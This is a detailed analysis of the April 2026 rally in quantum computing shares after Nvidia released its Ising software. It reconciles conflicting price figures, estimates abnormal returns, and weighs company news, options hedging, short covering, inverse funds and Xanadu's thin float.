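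Some published gains cover a different period from the one a reader might assume. Investing.com's 35.2 per cent gain for QUBT is the same as the launch-week gain, but it covers 21 sessions, from a close of $6.96 on 20 March to $9.41 on 21 April. Batycka describes a rally "on April 14 and 15", but the gains listed, 20.95 per cent for IonQ, 22.63 per cent for D-Wave and 13.28 per cent for Rigetti, are for 15 April alone. Over the two days, IonQ rose by 45 per cent, D-Wave by 42 per cent and Rigetti by 26 per cent.

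Several widely read figures were taken partway through a trading session. On launch day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *IonQ Soars 18%, D-Wave Climbs 15%, Rigetti Gains 12%* (2026) was close to the final gains, though IonQ and D-Wave finished slightly higher and Rigetti slightly lower. The next day, the same site's *IonQ Surges 10%, D-Wave Jumps 9%, Rigetti Climbs 7%* (2026) reported only about half of the final gains. D-Wave traded between $17.77 and $21.04 that day, so a report could have put its gain anywhere from 5 to 24 per cent, depending on when it was written.

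Baselight's gains for 15 April are also much too low for a full day, at 12.75 per cent for IonQ, 12.33 per cent for D-Wave and 6.91 per cent for Rigetti, although its closing prices are correct. Baselight probably measured from the day's opening price. D-Wave's rise from its opening price of $18.52 to $20.81 is about 12.4 per cent. The usual calculation starts from the previous close of $16.97, so it also includes the 9 per cent jump before trading began. Baselight's figure for Rigetti is close to 24/7 Wall St.'s 7 per cent only by chance, because 24/7 Wall St. measured from the previous close to a price of $18 during the session.

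The sources also differ by two cents on D-Wave's close on launch day. Arc Quantum gives $16.99, up 15.94 per cent, and Stoculator gives $16.97, up 15.8 per cent. Batycka's gain for the following day supports Stoculator's figure, because $20.81 is 22.63 per cent above $16.97 but only 22.48 per cent above $16.99. Some data services record the last trade of the session and others record the closing auction price, which may explain the difference.

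D-Wave's reported trading volume on 15 April was 90.2 million shares (Batycka), 96.5 million (Baselight) or 97.7 million (Stoculator). The lowest figure probably left out trades that reached the data services late. The sources differ more on how this compared with normal volume. Batycka's figure is 3.3 times the three-month average, while Baselight's is 4.8 times the 20-day average. The surge looks bigger against the shorter average because D-Wave's trading volume had been unusually low in the weeks before the launch. On Baselight's measure, IonQ traded 4.3 times its usual volume that day and Rigetti 3.1 times.

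### Nvidia's own shares

Nvidia's shares rose 3.73 per cent on the day of the launch, to $196.38. That was a third of Rigetti's percentage gain and less than a fifth of IonQ's, but Nvidia added more market value than either. Its rise was worth about $172 billion, based on Barchart's valuation of the company at $4.77 trillion. IonQ, which had 366.6 million shares according to Equibles' *IonQ, Inc* (2026), gained about $2.2 billion, and QUBT gained $189 million.

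Quartz put the combined value of the biggest quantum companies at $31 billion. Nvidia's market value rose by more than five times that amount in one day. Very little of that rise can have been due to Ising, which Nvidia gives away.

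## How much of the rise was due to Nvidia

QUBT would probably have risen on 14 and 15 April even if Nvidia had released nothing, because the whole stock market was going up and QUBT tends to exaggerate the market's movements. An event study removes that part of a rise. It compares a share's actual return with the return one would expect without the news, and the difference is the abnormal return:

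abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on a given day, and M is a market index's return on the same day. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share responds to the market. If beta is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the index goes with an extra 2 per cent on the share, on average. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the index does not move. Researchers usually estimate both by plotting the share's returns against the index's for a hundred or more trading days before the event and fitting a straight line.

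### An event study of QUBT

QUBT's gains of 11.55 per cent on 14 April and 15.91 per cent on 15 April look unusual even before adjusting for the market. Over the previous 15 sessions, from 23 March to 13 April, the daily changes listed by Investing.com average 0.37 per cent, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from that average) of 4.16 percentage points. The two gains were 2.7 and 3.7 standard deviations above the average. If the changes followed a bell curve, a rise as large as the second would happen about once in 40 years.

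The 15 fairly quiet days before the launch make QUBT's two April gains look rarer than they were. The shares rose 15.72 per cent on 12 May and 19.35 per cent on 21 May, according to Investing.com. Over the 16 sessions from 1 to 22 May, the standard deviation of daily price changes was 8.5 points, twice as large as before the launch. Using that figure, the April gains were only 1.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the earlier average. May is also an imperfect basis for comparison, since the April rally may itself have drawn in traders who made the price less stable.

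The next step is to subtract the market's part. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose 1.18 per cent on 14 April and 0.80 per cent on 15 April, according to closing values in FRED's *S&P 500 (SP500)* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Lightyear's *Quantum Computing/$QUBT* (2026) gives QUBT a beta of 3.8 as of February. If that beta is measured against the S&P 500, as betas usually are, and alpha is zero, the market accounts for 4.5 points of QUBT's gain on the first day (3.8 × 1.18) and 3.0 on the second. Using Google's beta of 3.75 would change each figure by less than 0.1 points.

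The Nasdaq Composite may be a better benchmark because it contains more technology companies. On 15 April the gains were "largely confined to growth-oriented pockets of the market", according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), and the Dow Jones index of older, larger companies fell. The Nasdaq rose 1.96 per cent on 14 April and 1.59 per cent on 15 April. A line fitted to the ten sessions between 30 March and 13 April has a beta of 2.0 against the Nasdaq and an alpha of −1.1 per cent a day. The closing values come from FRED's *NASDAQ Composite (NASDAQCOM)* (2026), WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/7/2026* (2026), Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 4/9/2026* (2026) and AM 590 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/14/2026* (2026).

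QUBT's abnormal returns, in percentage points, depend on these choices as follows.

| Index and estimates | 14 April | 15 April | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (actual gain) | 11.6 | 15.9 | 27.5 |
| S&P 500, β = 3.8, α = 0 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| Nasdaq, β = 2.0, α = −1.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 22.5 |
| Nasdaq, β = 2.0, α = 0 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 20.2 |

The alpha in the third row is negative because QUBT rose only 15 per cent between 30 March and 13 April, while the Nasdaq rose 11.5 per cent. With a beta of 2.0, QUBT should have risen considerably more, so the fitted line implies that the shares lose 1.1 per cent on any day when the market is flat. Over a year of flat markets, they would lose about 94 per cent of their value. The estimate is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which makes the last row more believable than the one above it.

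Ten sessions are far too few to estimate QUBT's beta reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 3.9, so QUBT could tend to move very little with the Nasdaq or almost four times as much. The estimate also depends heavily on 31 March, when the Nasdaq rose 3.8 per cent and QUBT 8.6 per cent. Without that day, the estimated beta would be 1.3.

This has a limited effect on the abnormal returns because the index moved by only a couple of per cent on each of the two days. Refitting the line with a beta at either end of the interval leaves between 7 and 10.4 percentage points unexplained on 14 April and between 12.8 and 14.8 on 15 April. The general market therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of QUBT's gain over the two days, which leaves about $350 million to $390 million of the $478 million increase in the company's value unexplained.

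That remainder, the abnormal return, cannot all be attributed to Nvidia because the formula subtracts only what the wider market explains. It also includes the effects of all other quantum news from those days and of any buying not prompted by news. A longer sample would give a better beta but would not separate Nvidia's effect from the others.

The larger abnormal return came on the second day, which is also odd. Nvidia's release was public on 14 April, and if investors had only been working out what Ising was worth to QUBT, most of the adjustment should have been over by that evening. Some may have waited for the analysts' favourable comments circulating on 15 April. Others may have bought because the price was rising, or because of the option trading that accompanied the rally. An event study of the launch day alone would attribute at most 7 to 9 points to the news, less than half of the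 two-day figure.

### What else happened

Nvidia released Ising on a crowded day, in the middle of a market recovery. The other possible causes of the rally were these:

| Date | Event | Company most affected |
|---|---|---|
| From late March | Stock market recovers on hopes for an end to the Iran war | All |
| By 8 April | Rigetti makes its 108-qubit system available | Rigetti |
| 10 and 13 April | Quantum shares start to rise | Several |
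| 14 April | World Quantum Day | All |
| 14 April | IonQ announces a link between two trapped-ion systems | IonQ |
| 14 April | IonQ announces a contract with DARPA, the US defence research agency | IonQ |
| 14 April | D-Wave's chief executive attacks Nvidia in a speech | D-Wave |
| Probably February | D-Wave reports $32.8 million of bookings | D-Wave |

The S&P 500 had fallen almost 10 per cent below its record by late March, then regained roughly 10 per cent to reach a new high on 15 April, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 4/15/2026* (2026). Investors hoped that the United States and Iran would extend their ceasefire and resume talks. The war had earlier helped to drive money out of expensive, speculative shares, so better news about it could be expected to bring some back. An event study accounts for this only in part, because beta reflects how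 QUBT normally responds to the market, and a sudden return of appetite for risky shares may lift QUBT by more than that.

Rigetti's shares rose when it announced a new system, but the wider market was rising too, and the system seems to have added very little to the price. Parameter's *Rigetti Computing (RGTI) Stock Climbs as Company Unveils Cepheus-1-108Q Quantum System* reported that the shares had risen 7.9 per cent before the market opened on Wednesday 8 April, following the announcement. But IonQ was up 7.2 per cent at the time and D-Wave 10 per cent, without having launched anything. The United States and Iran had agreed to a two-week ceasefire late the previous evening, and the Nasdaq gained 2.8 per cent that day. Suresh (2026), in *RGTI, IONQ, QBTS, QUBT, XNDU Stocks Extend 4-Day Rally*, names the same system as one of two causes of Rigetti's rise on 15 April, when the news was a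 week old and even less likely to have had much effect.

Suresh counts 15 April as the fourth day of the rally, which would put its start on Friday 10 April, two sessions before the launch. QUBT's prices fit this, as the shares fell on 9 April and then gained 7.2 per cent over the next two sessions, against 1.6 per cent for the Nasdaq. That gain is more than a beta of 2.0 would predict, though well within the usual range of QUBT's movements. QUBT's trading volume did not pick up until 14 April, so it does not suggest that news of Ising had leaked.

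Nvidia launched Ising on World Quantum Day, which is held every year on 14 April, and Arc Quantum thought it had chosen the day on purpose. In 2026 Google marked the day with a drawing on its home page, and IonQ's chief executive, Niccolo de Masi, rang the closing bell at the New York Stock Exchange. Investors knew the date long in advance, so its arrival told them nothing new, but the attention may have brought in buyers who would otherwise not have been thinking about quantum shares. Companies also save up announcements for the day, so several pieces of news reached the market together, and their effects cannot be separated using daily prices.

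IonQ had the most substantial news of its own. In a joint project with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, it had used light to link and entangle two separate trapped-ion computers, so that qubits in the two machines shared a single quantum state. Such links would let a company enlarge a quantum computer by adding more machines instead of fitting every qubit into one processor. IonQ (2026) called the result "a foundational technical milestone" and the first demonstration of connected commercial quantum computers. PostQuantum's *IonQ Photonic Interconnect* (2026) attributes the claim to be first to the company.

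The DARPA contract is for related work under a programme called Heterogeneous Architectures for Quantum (HARQ). According to Quantum Computing Report, the programme aims to build networks out of different kinds of qubits, such as trapped ions, neutral atoms and superconducting circuits. Arc Quantum called the contract major, though it said details were limited, and took it as a sign that IonQ's technology had left the research phase. A contract with a research agency is weak evidence of that. Both announcements were good news for IonQ, but neither came with a sum of money that could explain a gain of about $2.2 billion in its market value that day.

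D-Wave had less news of its own to explain its rise. Its chief executive, Alan Baratz, told a conference on World Quantum Day that Nvidia should be "shaking in [its] boots", because annealing uses far less energy than training AI on Nvidia's chips. Arc Quantum connected the speech with D-Wave's rise of nearly 16 per cent, adding, "Someone's listening." It is hard to believe that a chief executive's praise for his own product added hundreds of millions of dollars to the company's value. If investors did buy the shares because of the speech, they were treating D-Wave as a rival to Nvidia, while others bought them that day expecting D-Wave to benefit from Ising.

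On 16 April, *IonQ Rises 4%, D-Wave Surges 5%, Rigetti Gains 3%* (Moadel, 2026) attributed D-Wave's gains to its bookings, its $884.5 million in cash and a $20 million agreement with Florida Atlantic University. D-Wave had already published the cash figure, its balance at the end of 2025, and had probably announced the bookings in February. Moadel gives no date for the university agreement. The article also lists a jump in D-Wave's "sentiment score" as a cause, although enthusiastic comments are bound to follow a 40 per cent rise in a share's price.

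Moadel regards Ising as the broadest cause, but mistakenly applies the speed and accuracy figures to calibration instead of decoding. Suresh also puts Ising first and the companies' own news second. Arc Quantum reverses the order for IonQ, writing that the DARPA contract and the link "explain why the stock ripped 20%", and treats Nvidia as adding to a rally that had already begun. None of the three tests its explanation against companies that lacked the relevant news.

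### QUBT and IonQ compared

QUBT is the more useful company for such a test because it seems to have had no news. Suresh gives company-specific reasons for the rises in IonQ and Rigetti but none for QUBT, which still gained 11.55 per cent on the launch day. Rigetti, whose system had come out a week earlier, gained 11.50 per cent. These nearly equal gains suggest that something affecting the whole field lifted quantum shares by about 11 or 12 per cent that day. Perhaps 4 points of that came from the general market.

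IonQ rose 20.19 per cent on 14 April, 8.6 points more than QUBT. If IonQ would have matched QUBT's gain without its link and its contract, those two announcements added about $940 million to its value. This assumes that the two companies' shares respond equally to news about the field, which is doubtful. D-Wave, whose only news was a speech, gained 15.8 per cent, 4.4 points less than IonQ. IonQ's own news therefore probably accounted for between a fifth and two-fifths of its rise.

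The link and the contract may not explain all of the difference between IonQ's and QUBT's gains on 14 April. IonQ gained another 20.9 per cent on 15 April without any comparable announcement, again outpacing QUBT and Rigetti but not D-Wave, which rose 22.6 per cent. Investors may have needed a day to appreciate what IonQ had done. A simpler explanation is that IonQ's shares rise faster than QUBT's whenever money flows into the field.

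QUBT's return does not isolate Nvidia's influence either, because news about one quantum company can lift the others. This may have happened in late February, when all four jumped around the time of IonQ's results. Some of QUBT's abnormal return in April may therefore have come from investors buying the whole group in response to IonQ's news. The 7 to 9 points on launch day are best treated as an upper limit on Ising's direct effect on QUBT. Ising probably accounted for the largest share of those points, since Nvidia is much better known than IonQ and its news concerned quantum computing in general. The available prices do not allow a more exact division.

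### Users of Ising and the rest

If investors had been responding to companies' use of Ising, the companies that Nvidia named as users should have risen more than the others. Infleqtion is the best test because Nvidia named it for both calibration and decoding. On the morning of Thursday 16 April it was up about 16 per cent since Monday's close, according to Kawa, while IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti and QUBT, three of which are not on Nvidia's lists, had gained between 23 and 42 per cent.

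Kawa took these figures twenty minutes after the market opened, and Infleqtion's shares did better that afternoon. They closed 24 per cent above Monday's price, which was still the smallest gain of the five. Rigetti had the next smallest, at 29 per cent. On the launch day, Infleqtion had risen 12.2 per cent, barely more than Rigetti and QUBT. Nvidia had named Infleqtion twice, but this apparently added less than a percentage point to its rise, and on 15 April it gained much less than either of the others.

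The same pattern holds for the two groups as a whole. Between Monday's close and the close on 15 April, the two companies on Nvidia's lists, IonQ and Infleqtion, gained 32.2 per cent on average, while D-Wave, QUBT and Rigetti, which were not on the lists, gained 32.5 per cent. IonQ's own news pushed up the average for the named companies, so any benefit from being named was probably smaller still. Including Xanadu, which Nvidia had not named either, would raise the average for the unnamed companies, but it was so new to the market that there is no sensible way to estimate what it would have done otherwise.

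Five companies are a tiny sample, and Infleqtion may have lagged for reasons unrelated to Ising. Its shares had risen steeply in the two weeks before the launch, which may have left some holders ready to sell. A weak response to the market was probably not a reason. PortfoliosLab puts Infleqtion's beta against the S&P 500 at 5.03, higher than QUBT's, although the index explains only 31 per cent of the variation in its returns. With that beta, the market alone would have lifted Infleqtion by about 10 per cent on 14 and 15 April, more than half of its actual gain.

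Infleqtion caught up for a day. At the close on Friday 17 April it was 38 per cent above its pre-launch price, ahead of Rigetti and QUBT, but it lost 8 per cent in the next session. Nvidia's list had been public since Tuesday, so the late rise and quick fall do not look like the result of investors reading it and carefully reassessing what the software was worth to Infleqtion.

There is a reasonable case for buying shares in companies that are not on the list, since any of them can download Ising and the whole industry would benefit if Ising brought useful quantum computers closer. Nvidia's interest may also have persuaded investors to take the field seriously, and Moadel argues that institutional investors tend to follow that kind of credibility. Either argument could justify some rise in Rigetti's shares. Both are weaker for D-Wave, since better error correction would mainly help the gate-model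 machines that compete with its annealers, and weaker still for QUBT, whose optimisation machine has no evident use for Ising.

Investors therefore gave little weight to the use of Ising. They seem to have bought quantum shares as a group and favoured the best-known companies. Infleqtion's shares show no delayed gain over longer periods. They rose 21.3 per cent in April, according to Upstox's *INFQ Share Price* (2026), but all of that rise came before the launch. They ended the month at $11.90, about 5 per cent below their price just before Ising's release, while QUBT was still 24 per cent above its pre-release price.

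## How options, short selling and small floats enlarged the rise

Option dealers, short sellers and certain funds may have to buy a share because its price has risen, whatever they think of Ising, and their purchases can push the price up further. Some of the buying in April was probably of this kind. The effect is larger when a company has very few shares available to trade, as Xanadu did.

### Call options

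A dealer who sells a call option loses money when the share price rises, and usually hedges by buying some of the shares. The number depends on the option's delta, which is the change in the option's price when the share price rises by $1. Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 calls, each covering 100 shares, with a delta of 0.30. A $1 rise in the share price costs the dealer $30,000 on the calls, so the dealer buys 30,000 shares to offset that loss. As the share price rises, the calls become more likely to pay off and their delta goes up. At a delta of 0.50, the dealer needs 50,000 shares and has to buy another 20,000. If many dealers do this at once, their buying can raise the price further, and they then have to buy still more.

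Delta changes fastest when a call is about to expire and the share is trading close to the strike price, the fixed price at which the holder may buy. *Are Quantum Stocks Back?* (Martin, 2026) reports that IonQ's busiest option on Wednesday 15 April was an April call with a strike price of $40. April options normally expire on the third Friday of the month, which was two days away. IonQ closed at $35.77 on Tuesday and $43.25 on Wednesday. The standard Black–Scholes formula, with an assumed volatility of 100 per cent a year, gives this call a delta of about 0.17 at the first price and 0.82 at the second. A dealer who had sold 1,000 of these 100-share contracts by Tuesday evening would have had to buy about 65,000 shares on Wednesday to stay hedged. D-Wave's busiest option was an April call with a strike price of $20, which its shares also crossed that day.

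Traders had exchanged 189,000 IonQ calls by mid-afternoon on 15 April, which Martin put at six times the usual number. Options Analysis Suite's *IONQ Options History* (2026) gives full-day totals of 39,654 for 1 April and 48,051 for 2 April. On the morning of 16 April, Kawa wrote in Sherwood News that intense call buying "definitely appears to be magnifying the buying pressure".

Dealers do not publish their hedging, so its size has to be estimated. The 189,000 calls covered 18.9 million shares. If traders had bought all of them from dealers at an average delta of 0.50, the dealers would have needed about 9.5 million shares to hedge them, equal to half of IonQ's average daily volume in late March and roughly an eighth of its volume on 15 April. The real figure was probably lower, because many option trades close old positions or match one customer with another. Hedging could have added noticeably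 to IonQ's 21 per cent gain that day, but it seems unlikely to have accounted for most of it.

Dealers can also steady a price when shareholders sell calls to earn income, because the dealers who buy those calls hedge by selling shares as the price rises. Options Analysis Suite estimated that dealers were amplifying IonQ's price movements on 1 April and damping them on 2 April. Its *QUBT* (2026) estimated that dealers were damping QUBT's price movements on 15 May. Heavy new buying of calls close to expiry makes it more likely that dealers amplified price movements in the launch week, at least for IonQ.

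The case is weaker for Rigetti. Options traders favoured calls on its shares overall on 15 April, but the two most popular contracts were puts, which give the right to sell at a fixed price. A dealer who sells a put hedges by selling shares, then buys some back if the price rises. New put buying would therefore have held Rigetti's shares back at first, and they did rise less than IonQ's and D-Wave's that day. According to AlphaQuery, QUBT had nearly four open calls for every put on 21 April, among options with about 20 days to run. That indicates that traders preferred calls after the rally, but not when they had bought them.

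Small investors were excited about the rise. Suresh reported that sentiment about all five of the main rising shares on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, was "extremely bullish" on 15 April, with "extremely high" message volumes. However, these readings don't measure how much users bought, and the shares had already gained between 12 and 56 per cent that day when the article came out.

Dealers reverse their hedging when the share price falls. In the example above, if delta dropped from 0.50 back to 0.30, the dealer would sell 20,000 shares, and would sell the rest if the calls expired worthless. Dealers can also sell without any bad news, because call holders who take profits by selling their calls back free the dealers to sell the shares they held as a hedge. There is little sign of a rush to sell after the April options expired on Friday 17 April. IonQ and D-Wave closed that day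 above the strike prices of their busiest calls, and on Monday D-Wave barely moved while IonQ probably rose.

### Short sellers

A short seller must later buy back the borrowed shares and return them to the lender. Someone who sold 1,000 QUBT shares short at $7.27 on 13 April would have paid $9,830 to buy them back a week later, a loss of $2,560. The possible loss has no limit, so the seller's broker asks for more collateral as the price rises and can buy the shares back if the seller does not provide it. When many short sellers buy back at once, they push the price up and force others to do the same, which traders call a short squeeze.

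Quantum shares looked vulnerable to a short squeeze. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that activist short sellers, who publish criticism of companies they bet against, had targeted IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti and QUBT in the previous 14 months. Short interest around the launch, in millions of shares, was as follows.

| Company | 31 March | 15 April | 30 April | Share of the company at the first date given |
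|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUBT | 57.2 | 54.7 | 59.6 | 25% |
| IonQ | 80.9 | — | — | 22% |
| D-Wave | 58.8 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 16% |
| Rigetti | — | 48.2 | 50.4 | 15% |

The figures for QUBT come from Equibles' *Short Interest History* (2026), those for IonQ and D-Wave from Equibles' pages on each company, and those for Rigetti from Options Analysis Suite's *RGTI Short Interest* (2026). Equibles also lists a higher figure for QUBT, 30.9 per cent of its shares, but it is from November 2026. The 30 per cent in Benzinga's *Quantum Computing Stocks Short Interest Jumps Amid Valuation Concerns* (2026) is from May and seems to be a percentage of the float.

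At the volumes in the table, short sellers who held their positions through the launch week lost about $140 million on paper in QUBT and about $1.5 billion in IonQ. Relatively few seem to have closed their positions. QUBT's short interest fell by only 2.5 million shares in the first half of April, equal to about 2 per cent of the shares traded in that time, and by the end of the month it was higher than before the launch. D-Wave's fell by 6.8 million shares, or 12 per cent, and stayed down. This is better evidence of short covering, although some of the decline may have come before Nvidia's announcement.

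These counts can miss a brief squeeze. American share trades settle one business day later, so the count for 15 April includes trades only up to the 14th. Short sellers may have bought back QUBT shares on the 15th, the stock's busiest day, and others may have taken their place before the end of the month. Heavy trading would have made buying back shares fairly easy. On 15 April, 43.7 million shares changed hands, equal to four-fifths of the whole short position. At late March's volume, buying back every borrowed share would have taken six full days of trading.

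Daily figures do not suggest that short sellers retreated either. Equibles' *Short Volume* (2026) puts short sales at 34 per cent of reported QUBT trades on 13 April and 61 per cent on 15 April, and at between 56 and 63 per cent of reported Rigetti trades from 13 to 17 April. Many of these sales come from market makers, which fill customers' orders by selling shares they have not yet bought and then buying them minutes later. The increase therefore does not prove that more people were betting against QUBT.

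On this evidence, short covering accounted for at most a modest part of QUBT's rise. Unlike option dealers with hedges, short sellers who have bought back their shares have no position left to unwind when the price drops. But their buying stops once they have closed their positions, and the higher price may attract new short sellers. QUBT's short interest at the end of April fits that pattern.

### Funds that bet against quantum shares

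Some investors bet against quantum companies through exchange-traded funds that aim to move twice as much as a share each day, in the opposite direction. Benzinga's *Rigetti, IonQ, D-Wave Face A Quantum Rout, Bearish Traders Cheer* (2026) reported on 30 March that traders were increasingly using these funds. The IonQ fund had gained 34 per cent in a week.

Such a fund has to buy when the share rises. Suppose it has $100 million in assets and a $200 million bet against IonQ, and IonQ gains 20 per cent in a day. The fund loses $40 million, leaving it with $60 million, while the bet grows to $240 million. For the next day it needs a bet of $120 million, twice its remaining assets, so it has to buy back $120 million of exposure. In practice the fund holds contracts with banks, which buy the shares as they reduce their own hedges. Funds that aim for twice a share's daily change also buy after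 a rise, but only a third as much for the same assets.

By 16 April the fund betting against IonQ had lost 72 per cent in a week and the one betting against Rigetti had lost 52 per cent, according to Benzinga's *These Quantum ETFs Flip As Nvidia's AI Catalyst Triggers Rally* (2026). IonQ's gains on 14, 15 and 16 April alone would cost such a fund about 68 per cent. How much the funds added to the rally depends on their assets, which the losses shrank, leaving the funds with less to buy back each day.

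The same arithmetic makes these funds sell when the shares fall. If IonQ drops 10 per cent, the fund with $100 million gains $20 million, but its bet against the stock shrinks to $180 million, and it needs to sell more shares to raise the bet to $240 million. In July, as quantum shares slid, funds of this kind rose by as much as 108 per cent, according to Webull's *Quantum Stock Meltdown Sends These ETFs Soaring Up to 108%*.

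### Xanadu's tiny float

Xanadu had almost no shares for the public to trade. When a company lists by merging with a SPAC, the SPAC's shareholders can ask for their money back instead of keeping their shares. Crane Harbor, the SPAC that merged with Xanadu, was expected to contribute about $225 million if none of them did, and a private sale of shares was expected to add $275 million, according to Cooley's *Xanadu Announces Business Combination With Crane Harbor, Private Placement* (2025). In March Xanadu (2026) put the total at about $302 million, so almost nine-tenths of Crane Harbor's money had apparently gone back to its shareholders.

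Xanadu's *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the float. Most of the company's shares were Class A, which carry ten votes each and do not trade on an exchange. There were 255.2 million of these, and the founder and chief executive, Christian Weedbrook, held 46.4 million of them, more than all 43.3 million listed Class B shares. Private investors held 27.5 million of the Class B shares, bought at $10 each (Toronto Stock Exchange (2026) gives the same price). Crane Harbor's sponsor held 7.8 million and earlier Xanadu shareholders 3.0 million. No registration for the resale of these three groups' shares had yet taken effect, so the holders could not sell under one. Excluding them leaves about 5.0 million shares, less than 2 per cent of the company, worth about $37 million at the closing price of 7 April.

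The closing prices on Nasdaq were these:

| Date | Close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 10 April | $8.96 | +17.1% |
| Mon 13 April | $11.49 | +28.2% |
| Tue 14 April (launch) | $14.83 | +29.1% |
| Wed 15 April | $25.18 | +69.8% |
| Thu 16 April | $32.67 | +29.7% |
| Fri 17 April | $30.20 | −7.6% |
| Mon 20 April | $27.63 | −8.5% |
| Tue 21 April | $22.90 | −17.1% |
| Wed 22 April | $34.75 | +51.7% |
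| Thu 23 April | $28.85 | −17.0% |

The dates in published sources appear to conflict because Equibles' *Fails to Deliver History* (2026) lists each closing price beside the next trading day. It lists $22.90 beside 22 April, but Xanadu's registration statement gives that as the close on 21 April. Insider Monkey's *Xanadu (XNDU) Soars 52% on Nvidia Quantum Backing* gives $34.75 as the close on 22 April, while Equibles lists it beside 23 April. Baselight's *Xanadu Quantum surges 47% on 7.6x volume* (2026) gives a lower gain for 15 April because it again measures from the opening price, $17.12.

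Xanadu's rise looks less like a response to Ising when the dates are taken into account. The shares closed at $7.47 on 7 April and had more than quadrupled by 16 April, but they had already gained 54 per cent by the eve of the launch. They rose 140 per cent over the launch week, still more than twice IonQ's gain, even though Nvidia had not named Xanadu as a user.

Investors traded 9.0 million shares on 15 April, so each share in the estimated float changed hands nearly twice on average. Shares that had been sold but not delivered on time rose from about 27,000 on 14 April to 453,000, or 9 per cent of the estimated float, on 20 April. The increase is consistent with a shortage of shares, although clerical delays can also cause late deliveries.

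Regulators in Toronto halted trading in Xanadu five times on 15 and 16 April. BetaKit explains that a halt is automatic when a share moves more than 10 per cent within five minutes, and that trading resumed a few minutes later each time. The halts gave traders time to reconsider but did not increase the number of shares for sale. On Nasdaq the price peaked at $42.44 during the session on 16 April. At that price, all 298.5 million Xanadu shares of both classes were worth $12.7 billion, against revenue of $4.6 million in 2025. The private investors' shares were worth more than four times what they had paid, and many would presumably have liked to sell. Without those shares on the market, a fairly small number of buyers could set the price for the whole company.

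On 23 April Xanadu filed to register up to 293.7 million shares for resale, most of which would come from converting Class A shares. Xanadu's stock fell 17 per cent that day but reached $36.12 on Friday 1 May, then collapsed on Monday 4 May. The Quantum Insider's *Xanadu Stock Plunged 67% Pre-Market After Filing to Register 294 Million Shares* reported a price of $12 before the market opened. Webull's *Why Is Xanadu Quantum Stock Surging On Thursday?* put the day's fall at over 65 per cent, while Andriyanto's *Quantum Stocks Update* (2026) put it at 55 per cent. These two percentages could refer to much the same price, since a price 55 per cent below the 30 April close of $29.10 is about 64 per cent below the 1 May close.

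The planned resale had been public for more than a week by then, so the shares probably collapsed more because the sale was getting close than because it had been announced. The filing that Andriyanto describes cites closing prices from 30 April, so it is later than the 23 April version and is perhaps the final one that allowed sales to begin. Some holders had agreed not to sell for a time, but the private investors' 27.5 million shares alone were more than five times the estimated float. A buyer who had paid $36 because shares were scarce could expect many more to come onto the market. On 19 October Xanadu closed at $2.80, according to Equibles' *XNDU · Xanadu Quantum Technologies Ltd* (2026), 72 per cent below what the private investors had paid.

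## What analysts said and what the prices assumed

Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen thought Ising would be a critical catalyst for the commercial use of quantum computers because it tackled problems that may have been holding them back. Craig Ellis of B. Riley Securities thought better error correction could eventually do a lot for adoption. Suresh relays both comments from MarketWatch, and neither includes a date or a revenue forecast. Ellis would be right whether Ising helped to sell quantum computers in 2029 or in 2040, but an investor who requires a return of 15 per cent a year would value a profit in 2029 at 4.7 times the same profit in 2040.

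Ellis had been recommending quantum shares for some time. Tatananni reported in *IonQ Stock Initiated at Buy* that B. Riley gave IonQ a Buy rating and a $61 price target in August 2025, and that it already rated Rigetti a Buy. Barchart reported that Ellis had raised targets for Rigetti and D-Wave earlier that year. All eight firms covering Rigetti in August 2025 rated it a Buy, so another favourable comment gave investors very little new information. Banks also earn fees when companies sell new shares, as Rigetti did when it raised $350 million (Rigetti Computing, 2025), but there is no sign that this influenced what Sankar or Ellis said about Ising.

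Financial writers paid more attention to revenue. In the Invezz article *Nvidia Ising sends quantum stocks soaring*, Kumar (2026) attributed the surge to "renewed belief" and saw no sudden change in the companies' sales or margins. InvestorPlace's *The Week Nvidia Saved Quantum Computing* noted that Ising is free and that Nvidia "isn't writing checks to IonQ or D-Wave", but argued that the launch made a lasting recovery more likely because more reliable machines would bring in business customers sooner and Nvidia had staked its reputation on the field. The article ends by advertising a way to invest in an AI company that had not yet gone public.

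InvestorPlace expected Rigetti's shares to move most if Nvidia's plans worked out, because Rigetti's superconducting processors are fast and the company already worked with Nvidia. A trading tip published with Kumar's article instead recommended selling Rigetti during the rally and buying IonQ, since Rigetti had yet to show that AI could meaningfully reduce its error rates. The tip has the better technical argument, because Rigetti's error rate was still too high for the surface code to help. InvestorPlace also liked D-Wave, partly because its annealers do not need the improvements that Ising offers. That may be a reason to own D-Wave shares, but it does little to justify buying them in response to Ising.

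Writers at the Motley Fool, an investment site that has long recommended Nvidia to its subscribers, considered Nvidia itself the better holding. Nvidia is profitable and can sell its chips whichever kind of qubit succeeds. However, someone who buys Nvidia is really investing in AI and gets hardly any exposure to quantum computing. The brokerage Northland valued the whole quantum industry at roughly $88 billion, according to Gotrade's *Quantum Stocks Surge, HSBC Upgrades IBM to Hold* (2026). If Nvidia acquired all of that for nothing, its market value would rise by less than 2 per cent.

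### Price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of where a share should trade, usually in a year's time. On 20 April, the last day of the launch week, Northland began covering five quantum companies. It rated IonQ, QUBT and Xanadu Outperform, meaning it expected them to beat the market, and gave D-Wave and Rigetti the lower rating of Market Perform, according to Moadel (2026), in *Northland Crowns IonQ Best-in-Class Quantum Stock With a $55 Target*. Four of its targets compare with the shares' closing prices as follows.

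| Company | Northland's target | Above the close on 13 April | Above the close on 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | $55 | 85% | about 13% |
| QUBT | $20 | 175% | 103% |
| D-Wave | $22 | 50% | 2% |
| Rigetti | $20 | 32% | about 4% |

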